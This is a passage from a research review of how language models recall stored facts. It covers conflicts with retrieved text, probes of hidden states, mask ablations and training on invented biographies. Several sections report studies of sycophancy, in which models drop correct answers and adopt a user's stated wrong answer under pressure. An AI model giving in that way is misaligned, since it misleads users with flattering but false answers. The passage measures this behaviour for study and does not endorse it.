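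A model can ignore the document, however, and still fail to recall the fact. The paper's headline rates for this test, from 6% to 71%, leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's earlier answer. Its figures imply that GPT-5.5 kept its earlier answer for about 77 of the 100 questions, Claude for 61 and Gemini for 45. Some of the remaining answers may have been scored wrongly, because the automatic scorer could miss short surnames.

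### Popularity, plausibility and sources

Some models switch to a document's answer less often when the fact is popular. After giving its own answer first, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6% of the least popular third of facts and 71.0% of the most popular third. Claude's rates were almost the same as GPT-5.5's, while Gemini's barely changed with popularity. Missing knowledge probably explains part of the difference between popular and obscure facts, since models learn fewer obscure facts and the analysis doesn't control for whether the first answer was right.

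In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. They also measured recall without the false statement. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeated a false author, the prompt wasn't overriding a stored fact. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so for them the false capitals did conflict with stored facts. False capitals had less influence for more frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest.

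The wording of the question had a larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Both prompts contained the same false statement. So large a change is hard to explain by what the user wants, though "of course" might suggest that the answer is common knowledge.

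Models follow a false claim more often when the prompt makes a more coherent case for it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Models follow implausible claims less often. For example, Llama 4 did not follow a sentence claiming that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise reports that models rely more on stored knowledge when a contradicting passage is less plausible.

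Less evidence exists on the quality of the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how credibility affects a model's choice between two documents, rather than between a document and a stored fact. Agreement among sources clearly matters. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), researchers altered some of the passages given to a question-answering system. When they altered a quarter of the passages, the system gave the original answer to 67% of questions and the substitute to 10%. When they altered three quarters, it gave the original answer to 22% and the substitute to 49%. These results probably reflect mostly what the system read rather than what it had stored, because the unaltered passages contained the original answer.

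Some evidence from inside models also suggests that conflicting text in the prompt overrides a stored fact without stopping the model from recalling it. *CoRect* (2026) examined 500 questions with conflicting text and reports that the right answer often reached a high probability in the middle layers, then lost it before the output. The balance between prompt and stored fact also depends on the model's weights, so making many edits to them may disrupt it.

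### Users who dispute a correct answer

A user can challenge a stored fact without supplying a document. In the usual experiment, a model answers a question, the user asks something like "Are you sure?", and the model answers again. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average flip rate of 46% across ten models and seven tasks in an earlier experiment called FlipFlop.

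A changed answer is evidence of a fragile fact only if the model's first answer was correct and not a guess. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore uses only questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. When challenged without being given an alternative answer, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to 38.6% of these questions, Mistral-7B to 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B to 0.8%.

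The objection about new evidence mostly does not apply to these results. A user's doubt is a weak sign that the answer is wrong, so a model could reasonably become less confident, but the doubt gives it no reason to prefer another answer. Switching to an answer that the user names is easier to defend, because the user may know better.

Models usually give in much more often when a user's challenge names an answer. Gupta and colleagues changed an objection from SycEval, an existing test of how readily models give in to users, so that it named an answer. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 48.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Small details of the prompt also affect such measurements. On the same 36 questions, moving an instruction about the answer format from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B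 give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested two parts of a challenge separately, expressing doubt and naming an answer, in several open models with up to 32 billion weights. A bare "I think that's wrong" made correct answers unstable but fixed almost no wrong ones, whereas naming an answer moved models towards it whether it was right or wrong. Naming the right answer can therefore help. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when the question was repeated once. Telling it the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing, while asking in a fresh chat corrected none. The model was therefore probably accepting the answer from the user rather than remembering it, and it often copied the user's words exactly. A challenge can also help when an operator's system prompt has introduced a false claim.

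For frontier models, the most careful measurements concern moral judgments and arithmetic rather than stored facts. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven models, once with the user's objection and once without it. They then subtracted the rate at which models changed their answers without the objection from the rate with it. This corrects for changes that would have happened anyway. On the harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

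On the moral questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its answer rose by 38.1 points when a user confidently stated the opposite view, and by 4.7 points when the user objected mildly without stating a view. For Haiku 4.5, the mild objection had the larger effect, raising the rate by 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the confident opposite view. Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed in either case. A single flip rate therefore can't rank models for every kind of challenge, and these rates may not apply to factual questions, where the model has something definite to recall.

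### Asking again after the challenge

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model gives in to a user's wrong answer. They started with factual questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A user then pressed a plausible wrong answer in up to four messages, from a simple contradiction to an appeal to authority. Once the model accepted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked about the fact again, both in that conversation and in a new one.

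Llama 3.2 3B accepted the wrong answer for 300 of 313 facts. It then answered correctly 8.0% of the time in the same conversation and 89.0% in a new one. Because the two questions were worded differently, the researchers repeated the comparison on 46 conversations with an identical final question. The model got 16 right with the full history and 42 right when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The facts were still in this model's weights, but the earlier conversation often led it to answer incorrectly.

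Other models recovered without a new conversation. Qwen 3.5 9B accepted the wrong answer for 55.4% of its facts, but when asked again in the same conversation, it got 89.9% of those right. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model accepted the wrong answer for 62 of 67 facts, then answered all 62 correctly. Judged by flip rate alone, this model would look as fragile as Llama, but agreeing with the user didn't affect its next answer.

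A wrong answer after pressure does not always mean that the model still supports the false claim. Dutta and colleagues examined 126 answers from five models with the full conversation in view. The models gave the right answer 68 times, the false one 20 times and another answer twice. In the other 36 cases, they hedged or declined to answer.

Telling a model to ignore earlier pressure works less well than removing the pressure from the prompt. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on two multiple-choice datasets, for 14 combinations. Deleting the pressure restored normal answers in all 14, which was largely expected because deletion leaves almost the same prompt as before the pressure began. Instructions to disregard the pressure, or a user's admission of having been wrong, met the study's strict standard for recovery in only two or three combinations.

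Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly large model in this group, still assigned the user's wrong answer a probability 27 percentage points higher than normal on one dataset after an instruction to ignore it, though little of the effect remained on the other dataset. The objection about new evidence doesn't apply, because the user has withdrawn the claim. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

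### Text with no bearing on the answer

Unrelated text is the clearest test of fragility, because a user has no reason to want it to change the answer. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first found facts that a model could give by itself, then added text that contradicted, complemented or had no bearing on them. They report that models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases involving scientific questions. This figure applies only to those questions, which come from a biology dataset with invented organisms, though Jeripity Venkata later repeated it as if it covered all three kinds of knowledge in the study. The unrelated texts also stayed close to the topic. For a question about someone's occupation, for example, the added text was about occupations.

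In a more recent comparison, Tran asked four open models questions from TriviaQA, first alone and then with one sentence that a keyword search had found for the question. When the sentence didn't contain the answer, adding it made up to 70% of previously correct answers wrong. The models had just answered correctly without the sentence, so they can't have lacked the facts. But a search result looks like evidence, and a model may treat it as the source it should answer from. If the model replied that the sentence didn't contain the answer, the scoring would count that as wrong too.

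The loss can be much smaller in a complete search system. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on multi-step science questions and let them search repeatedly. On average, 6.7% of answers that were correct without documents became wrong with them. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. The figure is also an average over all searches, including those that found useful passages, whereas Tran's 70% is the worst result for sentences that lacked the answer.

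Unrelated text can also change how often a model repeats a false claim from the prompt instead of the fact it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant cells between the false capital and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this passage raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same length of text lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. The passage supports neither answer, so a preference for new evidence can't explain either change.

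A longer prompt may lower accuracy regardless of what the added text says. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell as prompts grew longer, even when the added text was only blank space. Closed models lost less accuracy than open ones. The prompts included the evidence needed for each task, so the losses may come from trouble using that evidence rather than from weaker recall of facts stored in the weights.

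*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which mostly used reasoning tasks, compared questions in the middle of a long prompt with questions at the end. With neutral filler, three of five recent open models showed almost no difference at up to 64,000 tokens, while a Qwen model lost about 30 points at 32,000 tokens and above. When the filler contained other questions, 76% of the models' wrong answers to a question in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler questions, compared with 22% when the question came at the end. The filler seems to have supplied rival answers, which can displace the right one even when the model can easily work it out or recall it.

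## Measurements inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't show where recall failed. The model may never have stored the fact in a usable form, or it may have found the right information partway through its layers and then produced something else. To tell these apart, researchers examine the hidden states, or switch off parts of the network and check which answers disappear. Two research groups that did this attribute the fragility to storage. One thinks a model's knowledge depends on the exact wording of a statement, and the other thinks the model stores a fact separately for different kinds of question.

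### Finding truth in hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. To build a truth probe, they run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, record the hidden state at the last token of each, and train the probe to predict from these vectors which statements are true. If the probe also works on new statements, the hidden states must contain something that separates true from false. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that in larger models even a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, can separate true statements from false ones across varied topics.

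Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used probes to test whether this separation survives superficial changes to the text. They examined ten open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. One of their four datasets, True-False, contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three pair questions with right or wrong answers and come from MMLU, OpenBookQA (questions that often need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

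They measured separation with a linear probe, a non-linear probe (a small neural network) and P(True). For P(True), they asked the model whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies, without using hidden states.

The researchers then altered the statements by adding one to five random typos, inserting stray punctuation, or rearranging the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also tried negation and machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for every altered dataset, since a probe trained on clean text might fail on altered text only because the hidden state represents the information in a different form. A new probe can adapt to that form.

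To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and more surprising text has a higher perplexity. Most developers don't publish their training data, so perplexity serves as a substitute for checking how much similar text a model has seen. OLMo's training data is public, and there the researchers could count how often short sequences from the statements occurred. Across the versions of True-False, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so perplexity is a reasonable but imperfect proxy.

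### How quickly the separation fades

On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The non-linear probe's starting AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four datasets. AUC generally fell as the changes made the text less familiar. Haller and colleagues measured robustness by the slope of a straight line fitted to AUC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means a faster decline. The table gives the True-False slopes for some of the models.

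| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |

These slopes can't be read directly as lost AUC. The paper calls them standardized, but several are steeper than −1, which would be impossible if both variables were standardized in the usual way.

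The slope also depends heavily on the choice of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the non-linear probe has a slope of −0.53 in an analysis of the whole exam and −1.76 in another analysis of only 11 subjects. Those 11 include three high-school history subjects, whose slopes are among the steepest.

Using the whole exam, Haller and colleagues compared all questions with the subset that the model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions started with a higher AUC, but it fell at least as fast. Their non-linear slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions, and their P(True) slope was −0.67, compared with −0.59. A correct answer to a question in its standard form therefore did not indicate that the underlying representation would survive a change of form.

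The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest slopes on both kinds of probe, although its difference from the old OLMo 7B model is within the margin of error. Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust. But P(True) gives the opposite order for the Llama models in the table, with the 70B model declining most slowly.

The choice of layers might explain this. The researchers tried only layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and two near the end, so they skipped most of the middle layers in an 80-layer model. They also picked the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered text. If a model needs a few more layers to process an altered sentence, a probe at a fixed layer can miss information that appears later.

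The linear probe's slope for Gemma 3 4B also needs careful interpretation, because it is 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on all four datasets. A probe that never performed better than chance would produce this result, though a very robust model could in principle produce it too.

### Does the model store the wording with the fact?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge that depends on how closely a statement resembles the training text. Their work is the main evidence from inside the model that stored facts are tied to their wording. The Yoda sentences support this best, because AUC fell as perplexity rose even though the sentences keep the meaning and most of the words.

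Typos are weaker evidence, because they can make a model misread the sentence while leaving the fact intact. A misspelled name splits into unfamiliar tokens, and the model must identify the name before it can retrieve anything about it. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that a model's hidden states matched about 40% of misspelled words to the original word, compared with 93.2% of correctly spelled words that were split into several tokens. According to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), particular neurons and attention heads help repair typos, including some in the middle layers. When the repair fails, the model is in effect evaluating a different sentence. A random change to a date or name may also make a true statement false.

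The repair seems to work well for very famous subjects. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports single-subject neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and the one for "Barack Obama" stayed the same under most misspellings of the name. At least in this model, the first step of recall doesn't always depend on the exact form of the name.

The results for translation and negation show that perplexity doesn't capture everything that matters. Translating the statements barely changed their perplexity but lowered AUC considerably. A French sentence can be predictable as French text even if the model has rarely seen the fact in French, so the result is still consistent with facts being stored in a way that depends on wording, or at least on language. Translation errors may also have contributed.

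Negation left both perplexity and the AUC of the hidden-state probes almost unchanged. The earlier probes that failed on sentences with "not" had been trained on sentences without it, so the fault was probably in those probes. P(True), which measures the model's own verdicts, became less reliable with negation, even though the hidden states still separated true statements from false ones. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls it hidden knowledge when a method with access to the model's internal computations identifies correct answers better than any method based on its output probabilities. Access failure predicts such a gap. The negation comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers retrained them on the negated statements but didn't retrain the model.

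Some topics were more robust than others, but familiarity did not explain the difference. Electrical engineering had a higher perplexity than high-school US history but a much flatter slope (−0.20 compared with −1.80). Haller and colleagues infer that adding training text on a topic may do little to make knowledge of it robust. But AUC for electrical engineering started at only 0.64, so it had little room to fall. The history entries are also about ten times as long as most others, which probably lowers their perplexity, because later words in a long passage are easier to predict.

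The study includes no natural paraphrases because, as Haller and colleagues explain, it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unusual enough. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on original answers and tested them on reworded answers to new questions, and they still reached an AUC of 0.926. This is only weak evidence against a strong dependence on wording, since the rewording consisted of opening phrases such as "To be precise". We learn little from either study about the kind of rewording that changes a model's answers in ordinary use.

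The probe results show that a sentence's surface form affects the information available at its end. Like poor recall of reworded questions, however, they don't show whether the model stored the fact in a form tied to particular wording or stored it more generally and failed to access it.

### One fact in six kinds of question

Elhelo and colleagues looked for differences between question formats rather than between wordings. They put each of 230 facts into six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true. Each format had ten phrasings. They then tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 points in its training, from early pretraining to the finished model.

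A fact counted as available in a format when the model gave the first token of the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after correcting for guessing. The format itself counted as learned once a quarter of the facts were available in it. If all formats draw on one common store, then

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other), E(t) )

Here E(f, t) is the point in training when fact f becomes available in format t, E(f, other) is when it first becomes available in any other format, and E(t) is when the model learns format t. The formula extends the earlier prediction about open questions and multiple choice to all six formats.

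The 47.9% failure rate is based on the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test the prediction. The rate was 50.3% in a 32-billion-weight model from the same family, but a stricter threshold of 0.8 lowered that model's rate to 33.5%.

A single shared store could still produce many of these failures if some facts are stored more weakly than others. The model may be able to recognize a weakly stored fact in a list of answers but not produce it unaided. A format also counts as learned while three quarters of the facts are still unavailable in it, and those facts may be stored too weakly for that format.

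The direction of the failures supports this objection. Leaving aside true-or-false judgements, which the model learned late, facts that became available in multiple choice carried over to other formats in only 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that first became available in a format where the model has to produce the answer. Elhelo and colleagues also note that recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one.

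A statistical test deals with part of the objection. The researchers modelled the log-probability y of the right answer to fact f, in format t and phrasing p, as

y = μ + α_f + β_t + γ_ft + ε

where μ is the overall average. The term α_f allows some facts to be stronger than others, β_t allows some formats to be harder, and ε covers differences between phrasings. If strength and difficulty were the whole story, the interaction γ_ft would be zero. In the final model, it explained 23% of the variation.

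This makes a simple common store less likely, but the test assumes that the effects of fact strength and format difficulty are additive. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so strong facts cluster near 1 in every format while weaker ones spread out, and that alone creates some interaction between fact and format. Differences between phrasings of the same question explained 39% of the variation, considerably more than the fact-format interaction did.

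### Switching off the parts behind one answer

Elhelo and colleagues trained masks to look for separate copies in the weights. A mask switches each attention head and feed-forward neuron on or off. Training changes the mask but not the model. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already used learned masks on individual weights to show that common neural networks often fail to reuse parts for similar functions.

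Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask for each combination of a fact and a format, such as the capital of France in an open question. They wanted it to select a small set of parts that met three conditions:

- Necessity: when the parts are off, the model should do no better than chance on this question.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters, so that the prompt no longer identifies the country. They then insert the activity that the selected parts had on the normal prompt, and the answer "Paris" should return.
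- Specificity: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

The training minimizes the sum

L = L_necessity + L_sufficiency + L_specificity + β L_size

where each term grows as the mask violates its condition, and the last one penalizes large selections.

The method found such sets in all four models tested. In the main example, which tested OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target question by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. When the prompt lacked the country's name, inserting the activity of the selected parts restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the target fell by 10% to 93% and changed by at most 2% elsewhere. The parts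 for multiple choice and true-or-false questions were generally harder to isolate than those for open questions.

The masks also work on phrasings that were not used to train them. For each format, the researchers trained on five phrasings and tested on two others. A set of parts that just happened to break the five training sentences would be unlikely to pass this test. The result is also evidence against a strict form of wording-bound storage, since the same parts supported the answer to several phrasings. However, the test leaves out the fragile cases, because the researchers had first discarded the three phrasings on which the model did worst and kept only facts that the model answered well in every format.

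### What the masks can't show

The masks are weaker evidence that formats share no parts of the model, because the training penalized sharing. If a neuron helps with the capital of France in both open questions and multiple choice, switching it off harms both, so the specificity condition makes the mask less likely to include it. The researchers also trained the masks for each fact one after another and excluded from each new mask any parts already in an earlier one.

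They later repeated the work without that restriction. On average, two masks for the same fact had 5% of their combined neurons in common, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. The overlap is small, though more than ten times what chance would produce. But the specificity penalty was still in place, so the masks still avoided shared parts.

Elhelo and colleagues argue against the idea that a model keeps facts in a common store and reads them with a separate mechanism for each format. If it did, switching off one of these mechanisms should impair recall of every fact in that format, and switching off part of the store should impair recall of the affected fact in every format. Switching off the selected parts had neither effect. They add that if a reading mechanism serves only one fact in one format, it already encodes that fact.

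This rules out the simplest version of a common store. One record could still link France to Paris, with smaller connections carrying that link into each format. Those connections could pass all three tests. They could pass even the sufficiency test because the inserted activity comes from a normal run, in which other parts of the network may already have looked up the answer.

A useful further control would be to repeat the search for the same fact in the same format, excluding the parts already found. Elhelo and colleagues suggest this experiment for future work. If a second set also passed, the first would be only one of several interchangeable sets, and researchers could conclude little about formats from finding different sets for different formats. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found in experiments on small networks that the usual criteria often fail to single out one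 explanation, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Reasoning around a missing part

Elhelo and colleagues also switched off the selected parts while the model reasoned step by step before answering. For questions about the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts selected for a question lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to let the model retrieve the fact in another way, which fits the earlier finding that thinking recovers facts the model misses when it answers directly.

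The researchers then switched off the parts that the model uses for the same fact in another format, choosing for each fact the format that did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8%, while answers after reasoning lost 11% to 31%. The researchers infer that reasoning uses the parts for several formats, which is plausible because a model reasoning about a multiple-choice question often states the answer in a sentence before choosing an option.

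However, the training had specifically protected direct answers in other formats from damage, but not answers given after reasoning. Reasoning also runs the weakened network many more times. Both factors would make the loss larger with reasoning, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how many copies a model uses.

### Signs that the model has the fact but doesn't reach it

Haller and colleagues and Elhelo and colleagues agree that a correct answer in one form is poor evidence of general knowledge, and that the problem extends beyond the choice of the final word. But their results differ on how much the wording matters. In the mask experiments, the same parts worked across several phrasings of a question, whereas in the probe experiments, changing the form of a statement weakened the signal. Both groups disagree with the access-failure explanation, which Calderon and colleagues support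 with results from WikiProfile. Three other studies of hidden states and neurons also favour it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they looked for attention heads whose output, when converted into words, names the task. For questions about capital cities, one such head produced "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were common to both kinds of prompt. The definition was generous, since a head qualified if a fitting word was among its top ten words for at least 10% of prompts.

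The heads tended to be less active on prompts that led to wrong answers. Boosting them made the model answer some of those prompts correctly, so the model already had the information that these prompts had failed to bring out. These results are compatible with the masks of Elhelo and colleagues, because switching off a head that helps with every capital city would harm many facts at once, and the specificity condition would tend to keep such a head out of any mask.

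Some evidence also suggests that facts about one subject share a starting point. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, the researchers replaced the name of a person or thing in a question with "X" and activated the single neuron they had linked to that name. The first token of the right answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for something else. As with the earlier results on these neurons, the effect was clear only in Qwen2.5-7B. All the questions were open-ended, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the same neuron for multiple-choice questions.

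*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries. At first, one copy saw each fact only as a statement, and the other saw it in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then learned new facts from identical statements. Afterward, both could complete the statement "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%.

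Jang and colleagues then took the copy that had failed and replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the one from the successful statement. Accuracy on the list entry rose from 0% to 96.3%. That alone proves little, because a hidden state so close to the answer may already contain it. So they also added one fixed direction, based on the general difference between the two ways of asking. This raised accuracy to 92.1%, and a direction derived from questions about birth years raised it to 91.0%. A direction from birth years can't supply the names of capitals, so those must have come from the model's weights.

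The facts were in this model's weights, but the wording of the prompt determined whether the model could retrieve them. Across sixteen ways of asking, accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence, and rose to 42%, 59% and 97% when the last two, three and four words matched. These results alone would have suggested that the storage itself was tied to the wording. The model is tiny and had learned each new fact from a single sentence, so large models trained on many wordings of each fact may behave differently.

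## Training models on invented facts

Jang and colleagues invented countries, so they knew exactly which sentences had taught their models each capital. Nobody knows this about a model trained on the web, which may have learned where Abraham Lincoln was born from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question and answer. With invented people, researchers know what the model saw, how often and in which words, and the model can't have learned the answers anywhere else. Palit and colleagues use invented biographies partly because they can control how new facts relate to the ones a model already holds.

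### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They wrote the biographies from about 50 sentence templates per attribute. One person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, went to MIT, studied Communications, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the simplest version of the data, she has one six-sentence biography, which gives the attributes in the order above and uses her name only in the first sentence. The sentence about her employer is "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms."

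The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models with 124 million weights from scratch, using only biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught it how to answer questions, but the model had to learn the test answers from the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the test people (%) |
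|---|---|
| One, with the attributes in the same order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different random orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41 |
| Five, reworded and in different random orders | 96.6 |

With a single biography per person, the model had memorized the text so well that, given a biography up to an attribute, it produced the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered few questions correctly, and more than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which come right after the name in the biographies. A model with 682 million weights also failed, even after seeing every biography 1,350 times. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, raised accuracy only slightly, so the fine-tuning had probably not erased the facts.

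Training on five sentence orders of each biography helped more than training on five wordings. When each person had only one biography, shuffling its sentences made results worse, so the benefit comes from seeing the same person's attributes in several orders.

### What the model links to a name

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time, no better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always correct. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe's predictions were nearly always correct even before the text had mentioned any attribute. A second probe was given only the person's name,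 and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

They think the model trained on one biography per person predicts "Meta Platforms" from all the text before it, including the birth date, birth city and university. If the sentence order keeps changing, only the name reliably comes before the employer, so the model links the employer to the name. In another dataset, the birth date always came just before the birth city while other sentences moved around, and the probe predicted the city much better once the date had appeared.

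This is the best evidence so far for wording-bound storage, although the fact depends more on the surrounding text than on the phrasing of the question. It also makes the WikiProfile results harder to interpret. Anya's employer counts as encoded in every version of the experiment because the model supplies it when given the earlier part of her biography. Calderon and colleagues test encoding in much the same way, using the opening of a Wikipedia article. Some of the facts that frontier models encode but can't recall may therefore be stored like Anya's employer in the one-biography model, so that the model can produce them when given the passage but not when given only the name.

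A model could still recall such a fact by first reciting the biography from its opening sentence. Listing related facts while thinking may help a model partly in this way, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't test this.

### When one biography is enough

A model doesn't need varied text about every person. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities to link attributes to names, and did the same for everyone else. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect, so the varied examples must resemble the facts the model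 is meant to recall.

In the other experiment, the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% with one biography per person. But questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary training data.

The basic result has held up in larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar findings in follow-up work that used a model with 1 billion weights and facts about 20 million invented people, and they cite another group that confirmed the result with Llama-7B. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned it on facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place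 of the real ones. When they added rephrasings, reversals and inferences that a model had written from the same facts to the training data, Gemini got better even at simple rewordings of what it had learned.

### The stages of learning a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million weights as it learned similar biographies. They never repeated a biography, and they tested the model on each person with sentence templates it hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing sentences.

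The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which attribute values are common overall. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level possible without any information about specific individuals. It learned who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, perhaps because the model needs several examples of the same person before it can learn that birthplaces belong to individuals.

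Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention. Until attention carries information from the name to the place where the model predicts the attribute, the training signal can't get back to the name efficiently. To test this, they trained a new model using attention patterns taken from another model at different points in its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from the first 1,000 steps or so, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model, probably because early attention puts most of its weight on words like "was born in" and little on the name.

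This partly explains the celebrity effect. When some people appear more often than others, the model learns sooner how to retrieve an attribute from a name, then uses the same mechanism for everyone. Training on a small group first and adding the rest later also helped the model learn more overall.

As soon as the model began to recall facts about individuals, it also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored a fact. Later training on new people quickly damaged the model's stored facts about the earlier ones.

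### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

In all of these biographies, the name comes before the attributes. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested questions that reverse the order. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order.

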